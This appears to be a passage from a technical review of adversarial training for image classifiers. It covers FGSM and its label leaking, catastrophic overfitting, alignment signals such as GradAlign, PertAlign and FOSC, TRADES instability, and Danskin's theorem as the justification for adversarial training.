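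In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained an ImageNet network on a mixture of clean images and FGSM examples. It classified 76.6% of clean test images correctly, but 88.7% of the images that FGSM had altered by 8 on the 0–255 colour scale, so the attack raised accuracy instead of lowering it. A second network, trained and tested with Step-LL, was less accurate on altered images, as expected, with 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on altered ones.

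FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient. Kurakin and colleagues argued that a single step changes the image so simply and predictably that the network can learn to infer the label from the change. They called this label leaking. It disappeared when the attack took several steps or did not use the true label. They also found it in the digit classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained two years earlier, where 79 of 10,000 test labels leaked. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused far more errors than the leak prevented.

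*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) found the same effect in attacks that did not use the true label, which suggests another cause. In a network trained on one-step examples, a step in the attack's direction can lower the loss instead of raising it. The altered image is then easier to classify than the original, even if the alteration carries no information about the label.

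The usual score fails badly for single-step attacks. Kurakin and colleagues compared several one-step training attacks by testing the resulting networks with FGSM at a budget of 8. The FGSM-trained network scored 85.3%, the Step-LL network 76.2%, and an ordinary network 37.9%. They attributed FGSM's nine-point lead over Step-LL to label leaking, and recommended training with Step-LL or a random target class instead.

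Even training with Step-LL did little against stronger attacks. An attack that repeated Step-LL over many small steps left the main Step-LL-trained network with 3.0% accuracy and an ordinary network with 1.8%. Against a multi-step version of FGSM, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one, with 23.5% accuracy compared with 26.4%.

### The random start and the collapse

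Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, revived FGSM training with a small change. They took the idea from "free" adversarial training, a method that uses each gradient to update both the image and the weights. It takes FGSM-sized steps, yet its models resist PGD. One difference from plain FGSM training is that it starts each attack from the previous perturbation instead of the unaltered image. Wong and colleagues guessed that any starting point other than the original image would do, so they used a random one:

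$$\delta = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(\eta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y))\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon)$$

The program adds random noise η, computes the gradient at the noisy image, takes a step of size α and clips the total change to the budget. Tramèr and colleagues had also put a random step before FGSM, with poor results against PGD. Their version changed each input value by either zero or the full budget.

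Wong and colleagues trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and tested them with 50-step PGD, restarted ten times.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
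| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped early | 70.93% | 40.38% |
| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% |

They concluded that FGSM with a random start is as effective as PGD training. This holds if the comparison is with the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues had published. But when they trained a PGD-7 network with the same speed-ups, it scored 4.6 points higher than their best FGSM network. It took 69 minutes to train instead of 12, and the timings suggest that it also ran for more epochs, so the attack may not account for the whole gap. It would be fairer to conclude that FGSM with a random start gives about nine tenths of the robustness of PGD-7 in less than a fifth of the time.

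Gradient masking does not explain the success, at least on small networks. Wong and colleagues tested networks trained on MNIST digits with a verification program instead of an attack. The program determines exactly whether any allowed change can fool the network. At a budget of 0.1 (on a 0–1 scale), it certified 96.8% of test images for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one.

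The two zeros in the table are cases of catastrophic overfitting, a term that Wong and colleagues introduced. The collapse appears even on the training images. The choice of learning-rate schedule or number of epochs can also cause it. Because the drop is so abrupt, practitioners can recover part of the lost accuracy by running PGD on a small batch of training images from time to time and stopping training when accuracy falls.

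### Why a random start might help

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, argued that the random start helps mainly because it makes the perturbation smaller. The noise sometimes points against the gradient step, and clipping removes the excess when both point the same way. The size of the effect follows from the formula above. If a = α/ε is the step size relative to the budget, then for a between 0 and 2 the mean squared change to an input value is

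$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\delta^2]}{\varepsilon^2}=\frac13+\frac{a^2}{2}-\frac{a^3}{6}$$

Plain FGSM changes every value by the full ε, so its ratio is 1. With a random start and a step of 8/255, the ratio is 2/3, so the root-mean-square change is 82% of ε. With a step of 10/255, this rises to 89%. A step of 16/255 pushes every value to ±ε regardless of the initial noise, so the perturbation is as large as plain FGSM's. Wong and colleagues' network collapsed at this setting.

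Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SORA*, though, that size cannot be the whole explanation. N-FGSM draws its noise from a range twice as wide and does not clip the result to the budget. Its typical change, by the same kind of calculation, is 153% of ε, much larger than plain FGSM's, yet it trains on CIFAR-10 without collapsing. Teymourian and colleagues think the variety of the perturbations matters more. Wong and colleagues had similarly suggested that training examples need to cover the whole range of allowed changes. The collapse they saw with a step of 16/255 fits both explanations, since a step that large makes the perturbations bigger and also removes all variation in their size.

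### Gradient alignment

A single FGSM step is reliable only while the gradient keeps its direction across the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure this with gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradients at the original image and at a randomly perturbed copy:

$$\text{GradAlign}=\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)$$

A value of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. Unlike the gradient size that misled Wang and Zhang, this measure does not depend on the gradients' lengths.

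Andriushchenko and Flammarion also used the measure to prevent collapse, by adding a penalty proportional to 1 − GradAlign to the training loss. This let FGSM training use larger perturbation budgets without collapsing, and brought its results closer to those of PGD-10 training. Reruns by Teymourian and colleagues show where the benefit comes from. They trained four types of network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using random-start FGSM with and without the penalty, and tested them with AutoAttack.

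| Network | Random-start FGSM | With the alignment penalty |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 42.48% ± 0.23 | 42.49% ± 0.39 |
| SENet-18 | 27.49% ± 19.44 | 42.41% ± 0.21 |
| ResNet-18 | 14.15% ± 20.01 | 42.49% ± 0.05 |
| WideResNet-28 | 0.00% ± 0.00 | 43.63% ± 0.34 |

On the first network, where random-start FGSM does not collapse, the penalty adds nothing. On the other three, it prevents the collapse and brings accuracy to about the same level. It did not work on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, where Teymourian and colleagues tried five strengths and none gave more than 8.65% accuracy under PGD-10.

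Low alignment is a sign of collapse, but penalizing it directly is only one of several ways to prevent it. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) simplified the method in two stages. It first aligned the model's raw class scores instead of its gradients, which halved the training time and gave better results. It then dropped the alignment term and kept only the noise, which still prevented collapse as long as the noise was added to the image itself rather than to the perturbation.

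### A collapse seen batch by batch

Most training logs record accuracy once per epoch, which is too infrequent to show how a collapse unfolds. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 and, at much shorter intervals, saved both the current weights and their running average over training.

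In the epoch-level log, accuracy under PGD-10 falls from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. In the detailed record, most of the fall takes about 75 batches. The table compares two saved versions of the network, 100 batches apart, from before and after the fall.

| Measure (current weights) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's | 0.82 | 0.00 |

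Clean accuracy rises as robustness disappears, so someone watching only clean accuracy would think training was going well. The averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout, although Pan had to recompute their batch-normalisation statistics first.

About 16% of the images that had resisted PGD-10 failed at least 100 batches before the median image. On most of these, the correct class had led by only a small margin.

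Pan then asked whether the training loss could have revealed the damage. Starting from the averaged weights w̄, the experiment moved in a straight line to the current weights w and tested the networks in between:

$$w(\alpha)=\bar w+\alpha\,(w-\bar w),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1$$

Pan reran the training attack at each point and measured the loss on the resulting examples. The loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along all twelve paths. On the six paths that ended at collapsed weights, the network lost 69% to 77% of its accuracy under PGD-10, mostly in the last part of the path. The collapsed weights did not have a lower training loss than the robust ones, so they were not a better solution to the training problem.

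The two ends of the path match the two ways of lowering the training loss that Tramèr and colleagues had described. At one end the model is truly robust, and at the other the attack misses the harmful changes. The training loss is low in both cases, so it cannot be used to distinguish the two.

Pan describes the collapse as drift. Gradient descent corrects a change in the weights only if the change raises the training loss. The loss barely changes along this path, so almost nothing pushes the weights back, and random noise can carry them further away. The flat loss was measured, but the random drift is an informal theory. It fits plain FGSM poorly because, according to Pan, the drift there has a persistent direction and eventually moves the average weights too. Resetting the weights to their average whenever robustness fell gave such a network only 38.34% accuracy under AutoAttack.

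A slightly stronger test attack would not necessarily have exposed the failure. Pan also ran a three-step PGD attack with steps of 2/255, and the network's reported accuracy against this attack rose to 86% while PGD-10 was breaking the network. The three-step attack can move a colour value by at most 6/255 from its starting point, and it follows gradients that have become uninformative.

### Robust at one perturbation size only

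Teymourian and colleagues took networks trained at a budget of 8/255 and tested them with attacks of other sizes. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 for a collapsed FGSM-trained network and a healthy one trained with PGD-10.

| Test budget | FGSM-trained, under FGSM | FGSM-trained, under PGD | PGD-trained, under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.17% | 0.19% | 70.87% |
| 5/255 | 91.33% | 0.04% | 64.14% |
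| 9/255 | 58.07% | 0.04% | 50.86% |
| 13/255 | 49.33% | 0.07% | 40.66% |
| 17/255 | 41.18% | 0.04% | 31.47% |

Larger attacks do more damage to the healthy network, as expected, but a step of 3/255 causes many more errors in the collapsed network than a step of 5/255 in the same kind of direction. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting, meaning that the model has learned to do well at certain perturbation sizes but does badly at others. Along the attack's direction, the loss peaks close to the original image and falls further out. FGSM's single step goes past this peak and ends where the loss is low.

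This shape also explains how label leaking appeared without true labels. If the loss beyond the bump is lower than at the starting image, the attack makes the image easier to classify. Researchers call these inputs abnormal adversarial examples, and training on them can make the distortion worse. PGD takes smaller steps, so it can stop on the bump.

Kurakin and colleagues had noticed an early form of the problem. When they trained with a fixed ε, their networks became robust only to that value, so they drew a new ε at random for each training image. Random starts also vary the size of the change, which is why Teymourian and colleagues regard them as a partial fix.

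Running FGSM at several budgets checks a finished model for epsilon overfitting and takes little compute. Accuracy that rises as the budget grows is a clear warning. A steady fall is weaker evidence that the model is sound, because Teymourian and colleagues measured FGSM at only a few budgets in the table, and accuracy could dip between them.

### PertAlign and the length of the warning

To rescue a training run, a program needs to notice the trouble before robustness has gone. Running PGD after every batch would do this, but it would cost more than the single-step attack saves. Teymourian and colleagues therefore proposed PertAlign, short for perturbation alignment:

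$$\text{PertAlign}=\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x',y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x'+\delta,y)\big),\qquad x'=x+\eta$$

PertAlign compares the gradient at the attack's random starting point with the gradient at the finished adversarial example. It measures how the gradient changes along the direction the attack takes, where the loss surface usually bends more than along the random direction GradAlign uses.

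PertAlign adds almost no overhead because training already computes nearly everything it needs. Training computes the first gradient to make the adversarial example, then runs a backward pass on that example to update the weights. Extending this pass by one layer, to the input, gives the second gradient. GradAlign needs an extra forward pass and about three times the memory when used as a penalty.

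For a small step of size α in direction v, Teymourian and colleagues derived the approximation

$$1-\text{PertAlign}\approx\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\|h_{\perp g}\|^2,\qquad h=\frac{Hv}{\|g\|}$$

Here g is the gradient, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes from point to point. The part of h at right angles to g is written h⊥g. Curvature therefore lowers PertAlign below 1 only if it changes the gradient's direction, not just its length. Doubling the step quadruples the misalignment.

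In the FGSM run examined closely in the paper, PertAlign began to fall at around batch 3775, about 50 batches (roughly an eighth of an epoch) before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. According to the paper's main text, PertAlign gives earlier warning than other measures, but the appendix shows GradAlign falling at the same time. PertAlign's advantage over GradAlign is that it takes less computation. Two other signals, the share of abnormal adversarial examples and the difference between predictions for clean and altered images, changed only after the accuracies had separated.

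Pan found a longer warning with a related measure, the cosine between the training attack's direction and the direction of a PGD attack. In three runs, this cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness dropped. The two warning times are hard to compare because the networks and the definitions of onset differ, and Pan's measure requires a PGD attack. The once-per-epoch statistics that Pan tried gave a warning in only 3 of 11 collapses. A gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy did not help either, since gaps of 15 points also occurred in healthy runs.

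Alignment can catch failures that a robustness test misses. One of Pan's collapsed networks had 43.2% accuracy under PGD-10 on validation images but about 7.5% under AutoAttack. Its cosine of 0.055 would have revealed the collapse. Another network passed both checks, finishing with 59.2% accuracy under PGD-10 on validation images and a cosine of 0.854, but its accuracy on test images was only 25.6% under 50-step PGD and 7.57% under AutoAttack. Pan attributes this to memorisation of the validation distribution and knows of no statistic from validation images that would reveal it.

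*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* proposes a signal that needs only one gradient. It measures how many input values share in the gradient:

$$\mathrm{PR}_1=\left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2$$

PR₁ equals the number of inputs, d, if all components of the gradient have the same magnitude, and 1 if only one component is nonzero. FGSM changes every input value by the same amount, so its direction differs most from the gradient's when the gradient is concentrated in a few components. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is √(PR₁/d). If PR₁ is a quarter of d, the attack points 60 degrees away from the gradient.

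The paper hypothesizes that collapse occurs when concentrated gradients meet the ℓ∞ limit, which allows every input value to change by the full budget. As evidence, it reports that training collapsed under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 but not under an ℓ² limit of 32/255, which restricts the overall length of the change. However, the ℓ² attack was much weaker. On CIFAR-10, changing every input value by 8/255 produces an overall length of about 1.74, some 14 times the 0.125 that the ℓ² attack allowed. The smaller perturbation alone might have prevented the collapse.

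### Using the warning to adjust the attack

Teymourian and colleagues built a training attack, SORA, around a signal closely related to PertAlign. It chooses the step size by comparing the slope of the loss at the two ends of the attack. If p is the sign of the first gradient g, and g′ is the gradient at the adversarial example, the relative slope is

$$v=\frac{p^{\top}g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

On a linear loss surface, v equals 1. A falling v means that the loss is levelling off and that a shorter step may reach a higher point. The rule for the largest step is

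$$\alpha^*=\min\left(\alpha_{\max},\;\frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}\right)\quad\text{for } v<1,$$

and α\* = α_max otherwise. The program uses a running average of v from previous batches, which saves it from making a second attack. It then draws a separate step size between zero and α\* for each colour value, to prevent epsilon overfitting.

With their settings (α₀ = 0.02 and α_max = 16/255), the step begins to shrink when v falls below about 0.68. On CIFAR-10, v almost never fell that low after the first few batches, so SORA was in effect FGSM with random step sizes. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 43.83%, about the same as N-FGSM's 43.95%, while PGD-10 training reached 46.15%.

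On PathMNIST, the adjustment was active throughout training, and SORA had 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM. Without the adaptive step size, SORA's accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45.56% to 17.23%. However, Teymourian and colleagues used PathMNIST to choose two of SORA's parameters, although they present it as a method that works everywhere with a single set. Raising α₀ alone from 0.02 to 0.05 lowered accuracy on PathMNIST to 19.90%.

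### Why these measures do not rank working attacks

Alignment shows whether a single step is still a reasonable way to search for the worst change, but not how robust the model is. For example, a logistic regression classifier's gradient for a given label points the same way at every input, so GradAlign and PertAlign are exactly 1 whatever the weights. They are 1 for a classifier trained on strong attacks and also for one trained on clean data, which an attacker can fool easily.

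The parameter tests for SORA show the same limitation in neural networks. On CIFAR-10, its curvature signal raised no alarm and left the step size at its maximum. Yet the choice of that maximum made a considerable difference:

| Maximum step | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5ε | 83.97% | 45.70% |
| 2ε | 79.84% | 48.70% |
| 2.5ε | 75.87% | 49.36% |

None of these three attacks failed, and the signal that detects failure gave no reason to prefer one to another. Choosing between them requires a robustness test and a decision about how much clean accuracy to give up. (A measure called FOSC is meant to do more, by grading how well a working attack has solved the inner maximisation.)

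A collapse still matters when evaluating a training attack, because once the attack stops finding harmful changes, further training on its examples is close to training on clean data. Researchers can see when this happened from a drop in alignment, but not from final robust accuracy.

### What the final score hides

In Wong and colleagues' table, plain FGSM scores 0.00% after the full training run and 38.86% if training stops early. FGSM had produced a fairly robust model and then ruined it, but the final score alone doesn't show this, because an ordinary network would also score about zero. The score can therefore depend on which saved model is tested. In the 2026 FastAT benchmark, which keeps the model that does best against PGD-10 on validation images, plain FGSM reaches 37.28% under AutoAttack.

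Averages over several runs can also hide the collapse. Teymourian and colleagues report 14.15% ± 20.01 for random-start FGSM on ResNet-18, which is exactly what three runs would give if one ended at about 42.5% and two at zero, so none of the runs may have ended near 14%. The average combines how robust a model the attack produces when it works with how often it fails.

Pan reports that two of four runs of a more elaborate single-step method collapsed. The other two averaged 50.67% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the average over all four was 29.1%. Pan then added a safeguard that resets the weights to their running average when accuracy under PGD-10 on validation images falls too far below its best value. With this safeguard, four runs averaged 50.45% and none collapsed. Four runs are too few to rule out collapse, and Pan calculates that the true collapse rate could still be as high as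 53%.

The timing of the reset greatly affected the final accuracy. Pan repeated one run with two thresholds for the safeguard, a fall of 8 points and a fall of 10. The two versions were identical up to epoch 18. The version with the 8-point threshold reset its weights in time and finished at 50.61% under AutoAttack. With the 10-point threshold, the safeguard triggered one epoch later, after the average had begun to deteriorate, and the run finished at 7.94%.

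## Measuring how well the attack solves the inner problem

Alignment measures such as PertAlign can show that a training attack has stopped working, but not how well a working attack performs. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) proposed the first-order stationary condition (FOSC) to measure this. FOSC estimates how much further an attack could have increased the loss from the point where it stopped.

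### How FOSC works

Let x₀ be the original input, x the finished adversarial example, and g the gradient of the loss at x with respect to the input. If the loss surface were a flat slope with gradient g, moving from x to another allowed point x′ would raise the loss by the inner product ⟨x′ − x, g⟩. FOSC is the largest such gain within the budget:

$$c(x)=\max_{\|x'-x_0\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\langle x'-x,\;g\rangle$$

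To find this maximum, split the move into two parts:

$$\langle x'-x,\,g\rangle=\langle x'-x_0,\,g\rangle-\langle x-x_0,\,g\rangle$$

Only the first part depends on x′. It is largest when every input value moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, which gives ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, written ‖g‖₁. Therefore

$$c(x)=\varepsilon\|g\|_1-\langle x-x_0,\,g\rangle$$

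Suppose an input has two values, ε = 0.1, the gradient g is (3, −1), and the attack has changed the input by (0.1, 0.05). The first term is 0.1 × (3 + 1) = 0.4. The second is 0.1 × 3 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.25, so FOSC is 0.15. The first value is at its limit, but the second has moved the wrong way. Changing the second value by −0.1 instead of 0.05 would reduce FOSC to 0, provided the gradient is still (3, −1) at the new point. On a curved loss surface the gradient usually changes, so the attack has to compute it again after each step.

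FOSC is never negative. It is zero if the gradient is zero, or if every input value is at the edge of the budget on the side its gradient points to. Computing it during PGD adds almost no work, because PGD needs the same gradient for its next step. For a plain FGSM example, FOSC equals 2ε times the total size of the gradient components that changed sign during the step, so it is zero if no component changes sign.

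If the loss surface is concave (it only bends downwards) within the budget, FOSC is an upper bound on how much more loss the attack could have found, because no allowed point can have a loss more than c(x) above the loss at x. This bound is not guaranteed for neural networks, where FOSC can be zero at a poor local maximum or even at the lowest point. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example in which the attack has to maximise max(x′, 0)² for x′ between −1 and 1. The best point is x′ = 1, but the function is flat for every x′ below zero, so an attack that starts there has no gradient to follow. FOSC is zero there even though the loss is as low as possible. Training on such a point is also useless, because the gradient for the weights is zero too.

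FOSC also depends on the size of the gradient. It can't exceed 2ε‖g‖₁, so a network whose gradients have nearly vanished gets a low FOSC however badly the attack has done.

### Does a low FOSC go with a more robust model?

Wang and colleagues first checked whether FOSC predicts how harmful an example is. They trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10, ran the same attack on the test images, and sorted the results into 20 groups by FOSC. As FOSC decreased across the groups, accuracy fell and loss rose roughly linearly. They also tracked 20 images through the steps of the attack and found that FOSC fell towards zero, while the loss levelled off at very different values. The same loss can be close to the worst case for one image and far from it for another, so FOSC is easier to compare across images.

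They then trained networks with 20-step PGD, using step sizes from ε down to ε/8, and tested each network against PGD with each of these step sizes. Training with steps of ε/2 or ε/4 gave the most robust networks. In the last epoch of these runs, the FOSC values of the training examples were also clustered most tightly around zero. The loss distributions were almost identical for all step sizes, so the loss would not have shown which attack was better.

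A second set of runs used a fixed step size of ε/6 and varied the number of steps from 10 to 40. Robustness and FOSC hardly changed. Twelve steps of that size can cross the whole allowed range, which may explain why further steps added little.

This evidence is suggestive but limited. FOSC separated better attacks from worse ones in only one comparison, over a handful of step sizes. Wang and colleagues also measured each attack on the network it had trained. The inner problem is easier to solve on a robust network with a smooth loss surface, so a low FOSC could be a result of robustness rather than its cause. Running all the attacks on one fixed network would remove this confound and show how well each solves the inner problem.

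### Weak attacks first, strong attacks later

In training runs of 120 epochs, Wang and colleagues found much lower FOSC values at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100. They suspected that the network was overfitting to strong examples early on, because PGD easily finds well-converged examples for a network that has only begun to learn.

To test this, they used FGSM for the first 20 epochs and PGD for the rest. The final network was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout. PGD also solved the inner problem better in the late epochs, when the share of examples with a FOSC below 0.1 rose from less than 30% to more than 35%. Solving the inner problem less well early in training led to a better model, so a low FOSC is not equally desirable at every stage.

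They turned this finding into a dynamic schedule, which sets a FOSC threshold for each epoch t:

$$c_t=\max\left(c_{\max}-\frac{t\,c_{\max}}{T'},\;0\right)$$

On CIFAR-10, c_max was 0.5 and T′ was 100. The threshold therefore starts at 0.5, reaches 0.25 at epoch 50, and stays at zero from epoch 100 to the end at epoch 120. The program checks each image after every PGD step and stops altering it once its FOSC is at or below the threshold. Each image gets at most ten steps, so the attack becomes practically ordinary PGD-10 in the last 20 epochs. (Friendly Adversarial Training also stops early, but its signal is a mistake by the model.)

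Wang and colleagues compared the schedule with standard PGD-10 training and with an earlier curriculum method that raises the number of attack steps over time. The table shows accuracies for the eight-layer network on CIFAR-10. C&W∞ is a 30-step attack that optimizes the margin between class scores instead of the cross-entropy loss.

| Training method | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 | PGD-20 | C&W∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
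| Standard | 66.31% | 48.65% | 44.39% | 40.02% | 36.33% |
| Curriculum | 72.40% | 50.47% | 45.54% | 40.12% | 35.77% |
| Dynamic | 72.17% | 52.81% | 48.06% | 42.40% | 37.26% |

The dynamic schedule beats standard training on every test, but its lead shrinks from 4.2 points under FGSM to 2.4 under PGD-20 and 0.9 under C&W∞. On a Wide ResNet, where the baseline is the network of Mądry and colleagues, the lead shrinks from 7.4 points to 2.9 and then to 0.5. Because the lead shrinks as the tests get stronger, part of it may come from the tests themselves. Wang and colleagues also don't report the spread over repeated runs, so we can't tell whether a half-point lead is meaningful.

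The schedule also raised accuracy under PGD-20 attacks transferred from another network, from 65.60% with standard training to 72.02%. These figures are within a point of each network's clean accuracy, so almost all of the gain comes from classifying unaltered images better. On the Wide ResNet, the schedule instead lowered clean accuracy from 87.3% to 85.03%.

FOSC is attractive because it measures how well the training attack solves the inner problem, so researchers can judge the attack without waiting for the final robustness score. But Wang and colleagues validated FOSC against final robustness, which they measured with PGD and C&W∞ a year before AutoAttack appeared. Researchers now consider PGD and C&W∞ weak tests.

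### Spotting unstable TRADES runs

FOSC has a more convincing use as an alarm. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, used it to diagnose training runs that looked healthy under PGD. They trained 18-layer networks with TRADES on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Two runs with identical settings and different random seeds gave these results:

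| Run | Clean | PGD-10 | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

Someone who tests with PGD-10 would pick the unstable network, even though its AutoAttack accuracy is about half that of the regular one. Square Attack uses no gradients but lowers the unstable network's accuracy far more than PGD does, which is a clear sign of gradient masking.

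Li and colleagues called a run unstable if its accuracy was at least eight points higher under PGD-10 than under Square Attack. The share of unstable runs depended on the settings, especially β, the weight TRADES gives to the difference between predictions for clean and altered images. When the learning rate was constant, all ten runs with β = 3 were unstable at a batch size of 128, seven of ten at 256 and none at 512. Across these batch sizes, all thirty runs with β = 1 were unstable, but only one of thirty with β = 6 was. When they lowered the learning rate during training, all three runs with β = 3 were stable and all three with β = 1 were unstable.

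In the unstable run, FOSC jumped in the epoch when the masking began, while accuracy under PGD-10 barely changed. The attack could no longer converge because the gradient kept changing direction from step to step. At the same time, training accuracy on attacked images rose to match accuracy on clean images and briefly exceeded it, much as in label leaking.

Some runs recovered without help. In one of them, clean training accuracy dipped and FOSC fell to nearly zero in the same epoch, and the weight gradient then shrank. Li and colleagues tried to trigger such a recovery deliberately. If FOSC exceeds a threshold at the end of an epoch, their program adds random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next one. It also does not save a network as the best so far if its FOSC is above the threshold.

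With this repair, the average AutoAttack accuracy of the unstable seeds rose from 12.92% to 19.99%, about the same as the 20.09% of regular runs. Their accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 27.63% to 24.50%. FOSC worked here because the gradients became erratic but stayed large. It would be a poor way to detect masking by vanishing gradients, which make FOSC small.

### Danskin's theorem and its missing condition

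The case for FOSC as a grade rests on the assumption that a better inner solution gives a better weight update. Wang and colleagues proved a version of this. If FOSC is at most δ for every image, the weight gradient used in training differs from the true gradient of the worst-case loss by at most

$$L_{\theta x}\sqrt{\delta/\mu}$$

Here L_θx limits how quickly the weight gradient changes with the input, and μ measures how strongly the loss surface bends downwards within the budget. Training then approaches a point where the worst-case loss is nearly flat, and a smaller δ brings it closer. The proof assumes the surface bends downwards everywhere in the budget, which implies each image has exactly one worst change. But when Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD many times, the runs ended in many different places with nearly the same loss.

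Danskin's theorem shows why having one worst change matters. Let φ(θ) be the worst-case loss of an image, which is the inner maximum in the training objective, and let Δ\* be the set of all changes that reach it. For differentiable losses, the theorem gives the rate at which φ changes when the weights move in a direction h:

$$\phi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in\Delta^*}\;h^{\top}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

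When the model's parameters change, how fast the worst-case loss changes depends on the worst-case perturbation whose loss rises fastest. If there is only one worst-case perturbation, the ordinary gradient of the loss at that perturbation gives the rate, and a small step against that gradient lowers the worst-case loss.

Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion, which became the standard justification for adversarial training. They stated that a nonzero gradient at any worst change gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed with a counterexample that this is false. Mądry and colleagues had proved that moving along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, and inferred that moving the opposite way must lower it. That doesn't follow, because the loss can rise in both directions.

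Cevher (2023), a co-author of the paper, illustrates this with a single weight θ in the lecture *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*. The attack chooses δ between −1 and 1 to maximise θδ, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ maximises θδ. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, but |θ| rises whether θ moves up or down.

This does no harm here, because |θ| is already at its minimum. An invented example with two weights shows how a step can do harm. Suppose an image has two equally bad alterations, A and B. The weight gradient of the loss is (2, 1) for A and (−1, 1) for B, and both losses change linearly with the weights. The program happens to find A and moves the weights by t × (−2, −1). The loss on A falls by 5t, but the loss on B rises by t, so the worst-case loss rises for any positive step size t. Moving the weights by t × (0, −1) would have lowered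 both losses by t.

To find such a shared direction, a program needs B as well as A. Latorre and colleagues' method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), therefore computes several adversarial examples per image and uses them to approximate the direction in which the worst-case loss falls fastest. In the invented example, the best direction is the negative of the shortest weighted average of the two gradients. One third of (2, 1) plus two thirds of (−1, 1) is (0, 1), so the step is (0, −1).

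Exact ties between perturbations may be rare in real networks, but near ties are enough to cause problems when the weight update is not infinitely small. Cevher's seminar slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, suggest that near ties are common. Attacks on the same image from different starting points ended at clearly separate perturbations, with losses concentrated around one high value.

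The experiments with DDi are less clear than the theory. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation gained robustness faster early in training with DDi than with PGD, and that their training was more stable. PGD still performed better on networks with batch normalisation and ReLU, the usual activation function, whose slope changes abruptly. They had no theoretical explanation for this. Cevher concedes in the lecture that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

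Linear classifiers offer a partial explanation. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) shows that training them on exact worst-case examples is a subgradient method. When the loss is convex, such a method can raise the loss on some steps and still reach the minimum if the step sizes shrink suitably. In the invented example, the program would find B after training on A, and training on B would undo part of the damage. This is only an analogy for neural networks, whose losses are not convex, but it shows that an attack can be useful for training without lowering the worst-case loss at every step.

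*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) had already noted that the theorem does not fully support adversarial training when the attack finds only approximate maxima. Latorre and colleagues added that even an attack that always finds the exact maximum would not fix this if it returns only one example.

### Is cross-entropy the wrong thing to maximise?

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) objects to the inner problem itself. Adversarial training aims to reduce the number of inputs that an attacker can get misclassified. This number jumps when a prediction changes and gives no useful gradient, so researchers use the cross-entropy loss instead, for both the model and the attack.

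Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on classification error, so training the model to minimize it limits the error. This does not justify having the attack maximize cross-entropy, because raising an upper bound does not necessarily raise the error.

Cevher's slides illustrate this with a picture of a dog and four possible classes. After one alteration, the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.26 and the other classes 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25. After another, it gives "dog" 0.49 and "cat" 0.51. Only the second alteration causes an error, but the cross-entropy is higher for the first (−ln 0.26 ≈ 1.35) than for the second (−ln 0.49 ≈ 0.71), so an attack that maximises cross-entropy selects the first.

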